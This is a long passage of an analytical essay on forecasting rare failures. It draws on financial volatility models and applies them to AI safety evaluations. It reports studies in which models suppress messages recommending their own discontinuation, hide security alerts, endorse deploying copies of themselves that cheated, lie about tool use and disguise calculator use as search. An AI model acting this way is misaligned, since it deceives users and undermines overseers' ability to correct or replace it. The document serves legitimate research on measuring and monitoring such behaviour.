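Stărică tested whether markets stay the same for that long. He took five blocks of 2,000 days from the S&P 500's record between 1957 and 2003, with gaps of 400 days between them, and fitted GARCH(1,1) to each. If the same parameters had held throughout, nearly all of the ten pairs of confidence intervals for each parameter should have overlapped, but only two did for α and four for β. He puts the chance of so few overlaps at no more than 3 in 10 million for α and 1.4 in 10,000 for β.

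He had first removed the week of the October 1987 crash from the data as exceptional, so the drift doesn't come from that week's data. But this also means we can't learn from the study how well GARCH handles the most extreme event in the record.

Stărică then compared GARCH with a simpler model in which the long-run variance shifts over time for unspecified reasons. The simpler model takes a weighted average of recent squared returns and assumes that volatility will stay at that level for the near future. For next-day forecasts between 1995 and 2003, he found no statistically significant difference between the two models. This makes sense because GARCH is also almost a weighted average of recent squared returns when α + β is close to 1.

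The two models differ more at long horizons, where GARCH's variance forecasts converge to a fixed level of ω/(1 − α − β). Stărică's estimate of α + β was about 0.996, which leaves a denominator of about 0.004, so raising the sum by 0.002 would nearly double the long-run variance. His fitted values imply a long-run volatility of about 29% a year, but the sample's actual volatility was 19%. Between 1999 and 2003, GARCH's one-year forecasts had more than four times the mean squared error of forecasts that set the next year's volatility equal to the last year's. Over the longer record, GARCH was better up to 40 or 60 days ahead, depending on how much past data he used to fit it, and worse beyond that.

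These results support using recent turbulence to forecast risk over days or weeks, but they give little reason to trust the model's forecasts further ahead. One response to drift is to refit the model often on recent data, as McNeil and Frey did with a window of 1,000 days. But a window short enough to keep up with a changing market contains too few extreme days to measure the tail well, and a longer one may mix periods when the market behaved differently.

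The shape of the tail may be changing too. Li and Peng let it vary smoothly over time and tested whether it was constant across 9,179 days of S&P 500 data. Their index is the same quantity as ξ, so a higher value means a fatter tail:

| Data | Average index | Range over time | p-value for a constant shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw losses | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Returns divided by GARCH volatility | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.31 | 0.019 |

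The p-value is the chance of seeing at least this much variation if the shape never changed. Li and Peng rejected a constant shape for the residuals but not for the raw losses. They attribute the difference to clustering among extreme raw losses, which reduces the independent information in the data and so the test's power to detect a change.

If the range for the residuals is right, the change is large. A shock twice as large as another is about 160 times as rare at the bottom of the range, but only about ten times as rare at the top. At the top, the shocks would also have an infinite fourth moment, in line with Prono's recent estimates.

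However, the evidence for this change is fragile. The main result, with a p-value of 0.019, uses roughly the most extreme 2.2% of days. The p-value rises to 0.11 with about the most extreme 1.6% of days, and to 0.42 with about 1.1%. A test with fewer extremes has less power, so these results do not show that the shape is constant, but they are a reason not to rely much on the main result. The changes also did not track crises. For raw losses, the average index was 0.304 in crisis periods and 0.312 in calm ones, a difference well within the margin of error. So even if the shape does change, knowing that a market is in crisis may not help anyone predict the direction of the change.

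Li and Peng also backtested daily loss limits for 2000 to 2026. Losses should exceed a correct 99% limit on about 67 of the 6,656 days. They exceeded a limit fixed on data from the 1990s on 123 days, including half the days of the 2020 pandemic crash. When Li and Peng kept updating the limit, losses exceeded it on 87 days, including 37.5% of the days in that crash. These figures make forecasting look worse than it is, because Li and Peng chose the crash dates afterwards, from the market's peak to its lowest point, and because their limits adapt over years, much more slowly than a GARCH forecast.

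Most of the improvement came from updating the typical size of large losses. A version that updated the size but kept the shape fixed failed on only 78 days. The ranking reversed when each forecast used only the latest 2,500 days, with 111 failures for the fixed shape and 75 for the updated one.

### Volatility measured afterwards

Torben Andersen, Tim Bollerslev and their co-authors used exchange rates recorded every few minutes to measure how volatile each day had actually been. When they divided each day's return by that day's volatility, the fat tails nearly disappeared and the results were almost normally distributed. This suggests that extreme returns are mostly ordinary shocks on unusually volatile days.

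But nobody knows a day's volatility until the day is over. Suppose a model forecasts volatility of 1%, the market falls 5%, and price moves within the day show that volatility was 3%. The fall is 5 standard deviations by the forecast, but only about 1.7 by the later measurement. The later measurement makes the fall look ordinary, but nobody could have had it the evening before.

The day's measured volatility also includes the crash itself. Suppose a price falls by 20% within five minutes and does not move again that day. The only nonzero squared move is 20², so measured volatility is 20%, and the day's return divided by it is −1. A fall of 2% or 50% in five minutes would give the same answer. Few days are this simple, but the example shows how even a catastrophic fall can look like a normal shock once it is divided by that day's volatility.

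The two ways of measuring volatility are related as follows:

return ÷ forecast volatility = (same-day volatility ÷ forecast volatility) × (return ÷ same-day volatility)

The last term is close to normal. If forecasts were perfect, the middle term would always be 1, and the residuals would be close to normal too. Much of the fat tail in the residuals therefore seems to come from days when volatility was several times the forecast. Engle's side can be right that volatility explains nearly all extremes even if the critics are right that this volatility is partly unforeseeable.

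Forecasters can also try to predict these surprises in volatility. Prono fitted a GARCH model to the VIX, an index of the S&P 500 volatility implied by option prices, and found that it helped forecast the volatility that traders expect in the VIX itself. But he found no evidence that the shocks to the VIX have a finite fourth moment. Some surprises in volatility are therefore foreseeable, but the part the model leaves unexplained still has a very fat tail.

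A model that uses only recent price moves also can't predict the first shock after a calm period, as the earlier GARCH example showed. In January 2015, for instance, the Swiss franc jumped when the central bank dropped a cap that had held the currency steady against the euro.

Taleb offers some evidence that large moves often arrive without much warning. He compared stock market moves above 4% with the moves on neighbouring days over 50 years, and found that few of them came directly after another large move. This is a harsh test of GARCH, because its volatility forecast can already be high after two weeks of 2% and 3% moves.

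### Crashes as individual events

The context available before a crash includes more than price moves, and Daniel Davies (2012) argues in *Black Swans, Fat Tails, and me* that people should look at causes instead. Davies, who made his career in equity research, agrees with Taleb that small errors in a model become huge errors in its tail, and adds that this happens even with a normal distribution. If an analyst estimates volatility at 1% when it is really 1.2%, an 8% fall is about 21,000 times as likely as the analyst thinks. Davies therefore sees little to gain from replacing a thin-tailed distribution with a fat-tailed one.

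He goes further than Taleb and argues that large crashes are individual historical events, each with its own causes, rather than draws from any distribution. He writes that the Great Depression and the Russian Revolution really happened and were not just inaccurate observations of some true rate of economic growth.

Crashes can still be foreseen. Davies thinks we understand them by their resemblance to earlier events, so rising property prices, stagnant incomes and growing debt can be a warning even without a model of random draws. He thinks Keynesian theory is the best guide to such events in economics, and says it has worked in dozens of recessions. He believes policymakers could and should have burst the American housing bubble before it led to the 2008 crisis. He compares economic policy to steering a ship into a harbour with moving sandbanks, and expects it to go disastrously wrong sometimes.

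Davies's approach can in principle cover the case that GARCH misses, because debt can build up while prices are calm. However, it is hard to avoid frequencies altogether, because checking how often the same conditions appeared without a crash means estimating something close to the probability of a crash given the context. Davies's main evidence is about how governments should respond to recessions, so it does not show that theory can identify crashes in advance.

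One of his readers suggested a more moderate view in the comments, that the risk of a car's brakes failing is a real probability, based on controlled and mostly known variables, while a similar-looking figure for a bank or a nuclear power plant has to be taken more on faith. AI failures probably include both kinds. Developers can run the same prompt thousands of times and count the failures, which nobody can do with a stock market crash, so Davies's objection is weak for failures that can be measured this way. It is much stronger for a failure that depends on an unusual combination of people, tools and events that no one can repeat.

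## The view that AI failures cluster in recognisable contexts

The case for volatility models carries over to AI quite directly. In GARCH, each day's return is that day's volatility multiplied by a random shock. For an AI model, the failure probability given context corresponds to volatility, and the randomness of a single run corresponds to the shock. We can picture each run as drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and failing if the number is below the failure probability for its context. The draw works the same way in every context, but the failure probability might be one in ten million in one context and one in a hundred in another. The failures look like freak events only when runs from all contexts are pooled.

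People who take this view claim that the probability of AI failure differs enormously between contexts, and that an observer can pick out the dangerous contexts beforehand. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the second.

### Where the parallel breaks

Even uneventful trading days provide some information about volatility, because a 0.3% move suggests a calm market and a 3% move a turbulent one. If shocks are normally distributed and volatility is steady, 100 daily returns are enough to estimate volatility with a standard error of about 7%. A catastrophe that either happens or doesn't gives developers almost no milder outcomes to measure. If a context has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about two million runs, with about 200 failures, to estimate that probability as precisely. A single successful run barely helps to distinguish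 a failure probability of 1 in a thousand from 1 in a million, because success is almost equally likely in both cases.

Because catastrophic AI failures are rare, researchers mostly study milder misconduct, which happens often enough to count. Their results are relevant to catastrophes only if catastrophes arise in similar contexts, or at least in equally recognisable ones.

In another respect, AI is much easier to study than a market. Nobody can rerun the October 1987 crash with less debt, but a developer can change one feature of a prompt and see what happens.

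McNeil and Frey found that very large market shocks remain possible even when volatility is low. Whether an AI run fails is a yes-or-no outcome, which has no fat tail of this kind. Once we know the true probability of failure, we can learn nothing more about whether the run will fail except by watching it. The danger is that the observer has the probability wrong. In the earlier worked example, 99.9 million uses took place in ordinary contexts. If one in a thousand of those uses really had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, they would add about 1,000 failures, and half of all failures would come from contexts the observer considered safe.

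### Under-trained tokens

At least one well-known case of bizarre behaviour has a simple, measurable cause. Language models read text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. During training, the model learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that OpenAI's GPT models could not repeat certain strings, such as the Reddit username SolidGoldMagikarp. When asked to repeat them, the models produced unrelated words, excuses or insults.

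The likely explanation is that developers choose the list of tokens from one collection of text and train the model on another. The username was common enough in the first collection to get its own token, but rare or absent in the second, so training hardly adjusted the token's embedding and the network never learned how to process it. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo searched models for tokens whose embeddings showed signs of too little training, then tested whether the models could repeat them. They found such tokens in models from many developers.

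A user who came across one of these tokens by chance would have found the failure inexplicable, but a developer with the list could have predicted it almost with certainty. This is close to the easiest case to predict, because the trigger is a single token and GPT-3 had only about 50,000 tokens to check. Nobody can make a similar list of every combination of task, tools, permissions and events.

### Experiments that change the context

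The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has run the largest experiment on which features of a situation make models misbehave. The experiment, reported in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), used 11 test environments that each gave a model a chance to engage in "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions that violate norms or human intentions. In one, a model that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress one recommending that the company discontinue the model. In another, a model acting as a spam filter could hide a security alert about an AI system.

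The researchers then varied 12 features of these environments independently. They called six strategic because those features affect what a system pursuing its own goals would gain from misbehaving. These included a conflict between the model's goals and the company's, a threat to replace the model, and human review of its actions. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, the date and the amount of irrelevant material. The team ran 23 models a total of 628,653 times and used another language model to judge each run.

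Some models misbehaved in very few environments. All 678 of GPT-5's unsanctioned actions came from one environment, where it failed to point out an incorrect automated decision in 30% of 2,248 runs. It took no unsanctioned actions in 5,309 runs elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.5 took 532 in two environments and none in 2,794 runs across the other nine. The environments where models misbehaved also differed from model to model. In one, the model reviewed test transcripts from copies of itself and could recommend deployment despite evidence of cheating. Llama 3.3 70B recommended deployment in 7,107 of 7,118 runs, and Opus 4.5 in none of 313.

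That makes it hard to compile one list of dangerous contexts for all models. The zeros are also weaker evidence of safety than they look. By the rule of thumb for zero events, 313 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. In 47% of its runs in that environment, Opus 4.5 voiced at least some suspicion that it was being tested. The high rates there for other models partly reflect carelessness, since many of them often failed to read all the transcripts.

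To measure the effect of each feature, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

log odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁ + c₂ + ... + c₁₂

The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The baseline b is specific to a model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature's setting. Doubling the odds raises a 1% rate to about 2%, or a 33% rate to 50%.

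AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that the most influential strategic features were giving the model an explicit goal and creating a conflict between its goals and those of the people it worked for. Each changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. When Järviniemi and colleagues looked at single models in single environments, 92% of the significant effects of these two features were in the expected direction. Instructions against misaligned behaviour and instructions about how independently to act also had large effects, while whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had only a small effect.

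Four features that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would together multiply them by about 5, and even twelve would multiply them by only about 130, far less than the 100,000-fold difference between risky and ordinary contexts assumed in the worked example. If dangerous contexts do stand out that sharply, it must be because of the situation as a whole or a particular combination of features.

In one striking example of such a combination, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Claude Sonnet 4.5 practically never disobeyed in this environment unless there was a goal conflict. The conflict was present in about 75% of runs and the model disobeyed in 53% of all runs, which implies that it disobeyed in about 70% of runs with the conflict. Anyone who knew the environment and whether there was a goal conflict could have predicted disobedience well. However, the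 disobedience may not have been misconduct, since the model often held back the email to ask the user for clarification, which could be a sensible response to a tense situation. When the researchers left out this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

### How much the known features explain

The same study offers a rough way to separate context from chance, much as market forecasters separate volatility from the daily shock. For a few models and environments, the researchers ran random configurations of the features 30 times each. If a model misbehaves in all 30 runs or in none, the configuration determines the outcome. If it misbehaves in 15, even someone who knows everything about the configuration can predict the outcome no better than a coin toss.

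The researchers then estimated how much of the variation due to configuration their regressions explained. Regressions on the 12 features and other details specific to each environment explained about half on average. Regressions on the 12 features alone often explained much less. These estimates are imprecise, and one exceeded 100%.

In one case both regressions did badly because neither included a relevant part of the context. The environment used a random seed to choose which transcripts the model had to review, and this choice seems to have had a large effect on the model's behaviour. The researchers left it out even though they had designed the environment themselves. An observer of real use would know much less about what to record.

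AISI concludes that unsanctioned actions of this kind "are not one-off failures", which seems right within these environments, but it is less clear how far the results apply outside them. In early versions of the tests the researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour, and for some environments they had to rewrite large parts or try around a dozen changes to produce it. They tried each change on random mixes of features and models to avoid tuning the tests to confirm their expectations, but they also gave extra weight to conditions they expected to cause trouble. The experiment can therefore show what raises or lowers the rate of such behaviour, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

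Unusual conditions can be visible in advance outside simulations too. In the 2026 cybersecurity tests that led to real incidents, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters.

### Predicting failure from the prompt alone

The AISI researchers knew which features they had changed. In normal use, a monitor has to identify warning signs without that knowledge, ideally before the model responds. Two studies tested whether this is possible for ordinary mistakes.

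Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, looked at how predictable a model finds the text that it is given. One measure is each token's *surprisal*:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the token given the preceding text)

A token with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. The researchers combined surprisal with three related measures, including how uncertain the model was about the next token, and trained simple classifiers to predict whether the model would go wrong. The tasks involved idioms, metaphors and metonymy (such as "Washington" for the American government), where a model must work out from context whether a phrase is literal.

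The classifiers' F1 scores combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of errors caught, on a scale from 0 to 100. For a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, the score reached 98.9 on one task, but much simpler methods got the same score. A classifier that flagged every input would also get 98.9 if the model was wrong about 98% of the time, so the score is probably not evidence that the classifier could tell the model's errors from its correct answers.

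The results for the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, are more informative. On four of the five tasks, the simple methods had F1 scores of zero. The new measures scored between 6 and 34 with a small neural network as the classifier, and between 12 and 40 when the researchers also gave it the location of the difficult phrase. The input therefore contained some warning that the simple methods missed, but not much. Scores were lower than for the small model partly because high F1 scores are harder to reach when errors are less common. That is a bad sign for predicting catastrophes, which are far rarer than these mistakes.

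Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tried to predict failures from the model's internal state. They damaged prompts by deleting words, replacing them, scrambling their spelling or inserting irrelevant sentences, without changing the correct answer. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, to predict whether the model would still answer correctly. The probe used only the first layer's output at the end of the prompt, so it could predict a failure before the model had written anything.

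Across five models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC averaged between 0.75 and 0.80. When Garg and Beck flagged the 10% of prompts with the highest predicted risk, they caught between 16% and 33% of the failures, compared with 10% if they had flagged prompts at random. Between 58% and 77% of the flagged prompts led to failures.

These figures imply that between a sixth and a half of the prompts failed. When failures are that common, flagging 10% of prompts cannot catch them all. If 40% of prompts fail, even a perfect monitor would catch only a quarter of the failures. When failures are rare, the problem is that very few flagged uses fail. In the best result, flagged prompts were about 3.3 times as likely to fail as prompts overall. At the same ratio, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses would occur in about one flagged use in 30,000. A perfect monitor that flagged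 10% of uses would catch every failure, but only one flagged use in 10,000 would fail.

The probe may also have detected little more than how corrupted each prompt was, because the scores combine results from prompts with 10% to 100% corruption. That would still be a legitimate prediction from context, like a monitor's prediction of failure from a task's difficulty.

### Replaying real conversations

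None of these experiments used a representative sample of what people ask AI systems to do. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, the forecasting method mentioned earlier, comes much closer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
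2. The unreleased model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another model, with fixed instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour, grades every response. The share that it marks as bad is the forecast.
5. After the release, they apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they finalised the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates.

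Real conversations have an advantage over traditional tests: models do not seem to recognise them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled about 5% of the real conversations and about 5% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests.

The forecasts were often good. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so that a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. Some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses, were:

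| Misbehaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast | Actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers also compared the method with OpenAI's usual test set of difficult prompts, which covers only disallowed content. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). But three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test set gave no prediction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in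 7. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. The simulation was probably better, but the 92% and 54% figures exaggerate the difference.

Another headline result is a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of predicted and actual rates, over 60 forecasts. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the actual rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000. The published figures for that model give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates.

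That simple forecast was also hard to beat on accuracy. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the preregistered measure (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, nobody knows in advance which categories those will be, and the simple forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor in all of them.

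### Calculator hacking and the missing context

The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was about 21 times higher. Earlier, the method had partly succeeded with this behaviour, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. A later test showed that the automated audit would have found it before that model's release.

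To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations were the same, any gap between the replayed and real rates, apart from sampling noise, must come from differences between the simulated and real environments. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's results on conversations from GPT-5.2 to isolate the effect of using older conversations. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

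Williams and colleagues find this encouraging, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. They suspect the main problem was a difference in the software used to sample responses, which they have since fixed. But tools and their responses are also part of the context, and the miss shows that a forecast based on real conversations can still be badly wrong if the rest of the context is unrealistic.

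This matters most for agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in one task. In a separate test with about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, OpenAI had a language model imitate the tools' responses. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool calls, another model trying to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without that access, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

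Other results suggest that the choice of conversations also matters. When the team repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work as in the other categories. They attribute this to the lack of such work in the old conversations. For a single model, the median week-to-week variation in rates of misbehaviour was larger than the median change between one model and the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the weekly variation.

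All this supports the claim that context strongly influences how often models misbehave. It does not show that failures cluster in a few recognisable contexts, because Williams and colleagues publish only the total for each category, not which conversations produced the failures. A developer with the underlying data could check whether the failures cluster this way.

The method also cannot rule out the rarest failures. With about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, the researchers could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 responses. Even this limit assumes the audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour just below the limit could occur about 70,000 times a day.

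Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample more heavily from conversations likely to go wrong and then correct for the imbalance. In the worked example, this would mean drawing most of the tests from the risky 0.1% of uses. Rare failures could then be measured with far fewer tests, if the developer already knows which conversations are risky. The method would help little in measuring failures that arise in conversations nobody suspects, or that depend on a new tool not used in any past conversation.

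## The view that the tail can be forecast without identifying contexts

Testing the riskiest conversations more heavily helps only a developer who already knows which ones are risky. Jones and colleagues instead take a random sample of queries, measure the failure probability of each, and use the few highest values to estimate the highest failure probability in a much larger sample. They do not need to know what makes those few queries risky or to observe any failures during the test, whereas OpenAI's Deployment Simulation relies on counting failures.

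### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Suppose the worst of 100 test queries has a 1 in a million chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A developer wants to know the chance of failure for the worst of 100,000.

Extending the trend in p itself doesn't work. It rose a hundredfold when the number of queries rose tenfold, so it would reach 1% at 10,000 queries, 100% at 100,000 and an impossible 10,000% at a million. Jones and colleagues instead convert each p into a score, using natural logarithms:

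score = −log(−log p)

The inner part, −log p, is zero when failure is certain and grows as p shrinks. The outer logarithm makes the score rise without limit as p approaches 1, so a straight line through the scores never gives a probability above 1.

In the example, −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a fall of one third. If the scores follow a straight line, −log p falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries:

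| Queries | −log p for the worst query | Score | Failure probability of the worst query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% (forecast) |

Two points are too few for a reliable line, so the method uses the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 test queries, the highest score stands for a one-in-1,000 query, the second highest for a one-in-500 query and the tenth for a one-in-100 query. The researchers use least squares to fit a line relating the scores to the logarithms of these frequencies, then extend it to rarer queries.

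They use the line to make three kinds of forecast. The *worst-query risk* is the highest p among the deployment queries, as in the table. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose p exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every query once. In the example, the worst of the 100,000 queries fails only 1.7% of the time, but the aggregate risk is about 10% because hundreds of slightly less risky queries add to it.

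### Why the line might be straight

The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, which McNeil and Frey applied to market shocks. The theory allows for power-law tails, tails that stop at a fixed upper limit, and the Gumbel case, in which the tail thins out roughly exponentially (ξ = 0 in McNeil and Frey's formula). In an exponential tail, each fixed rise in the score divides the number of queries with higher scores by the same factor, so the frequencies form a straight line when plotted against the score on a logarithmic frequency scale.

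The theory does not settle which case applies to a language model's scores. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel case by analogy with training. When developers train a model with more computing power, the logarithm of its average prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power. Picking the worst of n queries is a crude form of optimisation, so more queries might work like more computing power. This is an intuition, not a derivation, and it could be wrong. If no query could push p above 20%, for example, the scores would have an upper limit and the extrapolated line would eventually pass it. The case for the method therefore rests mostly on how well it has worked.

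### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues asked whether models would reveal information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers divided these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Sampling enough responses to measure p for every query would have taken too much computation, so they mostly calculated the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the network.

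They compared their method with a *log-normal* baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and so relies on typical queries to predict extreme ones. In the table, an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

| | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Average error, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
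| Average error, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average, even if every forecast in the 72% was off by a full factor of ten. Some of these errors are harmless, because the experiment included probabilities as low as 10^(−30), and no developer needs to distinguish that from 10^(−34).

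A smaller experiment came closer to what developers care about. The researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to 10,000 queries and counted any response that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 1.5. When no test query elicited the information more than half the time but some deployment query did, the forecasts anticipated this in 75% of cases. The errors were smaller than in the main experiment partly because the probabilities were much higher, which left less room for an error of several orders of magnitude.

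The method also worked when nobody was trying to cause harm. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for its product, and asked the model multiple-choice questions that gave it a chance to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The average error was 0.06, against 0.12 for the baseline. Where no system prompt in the test had made the model prefer the bad option, the error was 0.19 for the method and 0.28 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

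Two features of these experiments made forecasting easier than it would be in practice. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas one day of ChatGPT use is more than a million times larger than a test of 1,000 queries. The test and deployment queries for each substance also came from the same model following the same instruction, so the deployment probably contained little that the test did not.

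### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically why such a forecast goes wrong. For many distributions, the error is approximately

forecast score − actual score = rank error + curvature error − missing-mode error

The *rank error* arises because the method has to estimate how rare each of its ten queries is. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but the true rarity varies from sample to sample and averages about one in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. It treats the tenth-highest score as a one-in-100 event, which is very close to the true average. The line therefore rises too fast, and the forecast tends to be too high. In the worked example, if the worst of 100,000 queries had a failure probability of 1.7%, the average forecast from 1,000 queries would be about 4%.

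This bias fits what Jones and colleagues observed. Only 34% of their forecasts were too low, and their overestimates grew as they extrapolated further. Different assumptions about how rare the top scores are can remove the average bias, but the random scatter remains.

The *curvature error* depends on the model. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than a straight line as queries get rarer, and too low if they rise faster.

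The *missing-mode error* occurs when deployment contains a failure mode, a kind of failure with its own cause and triggering contexts, that did not appear in the test. It always makes the forecast too low, and it is the most worrying error for anyone concerned with catastrophes. Suppose a mode affects one query in 10,000. The chance that a test of 1,000 queries contains no example is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. The chance that 100,000 deployment queries contain at least one is 1 − 0.9999^100,000, or about 99.995%. The developer would therefore probably fit the line to queries unrelated to this mode, and would almost certainly encounter it in deployment.

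If each of these queries fails half the time, the 100,000 deployment queries would include about ten of them and produce about five failures. The forecast in the worked example would put the worst query's chance of failure at 1.7% and the expected number of failures at about 0.1. By the rule of thumb for zero events, the developer would need about 30,000 test queries for a 95% chance of including at least one example. One example might not be enough, since a single high score among ten can change the line's slope unpredictably.

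A missing mode is much like one of Sornette's dragon-kings, but Schwarzer and Niekum could test for such outliers on thousands of real prompts instead of a handful of crashes. They took messages to ChatGPT that had been marked as toxic and measured how likely a model was to begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast made from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

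The eleven tests are not independent, because the models came from two families and faced prompts from one collection. An offensive first word is also far less severe than a catastrophe. But the result is a serious problem for the method, because it comes from real users and the errors were underestimates of the risk.

### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's behaviour on common queries carries no information about its behaviour on rare ones, a better formula cannot help a forecaster who sees only the common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. Their *forecastability training* repeats three steps:

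1. Split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment.
2. Forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set and measure the error.
3. Adjust the model slightly to reduce that error.

A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In a trial without protection against this, the forecasts improved while the highest probability of a leaked secret rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment to an input's score that would raise its risk. It also penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

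In one experiment, the system prompt gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it. Each user prompt was an attempt to extract the password. In the other experiment, a simple program had to cross a grid to reach a goal without stepping on traps. The risk score was the gap between the program's expected result and the best possible one.

The researchers built both experiments so that a rare, dangerous kind of input would usually be missing from the test and present in deployment. They then compared their training with training that simply minimised risk, and tried adding a *calibration* step, a correction to the forecasts based on past errors:

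| | Password game | Grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of inputs of the rare, dangerous kind | 0.32% | about 0.15% |
| Test inputs | 44 | 96 |
| Deployment inputs | 891 | 1,920 |
| Cut in squared error from forecastability training | about 60 times | 14 times |
| Cut from training for low risk | less than 6 times | 15 times |
| Cut from forecastability training with calibration | about 75 times | 52 times |
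| Cut from training for low risk with calibration | less than 6 times | 26 times |

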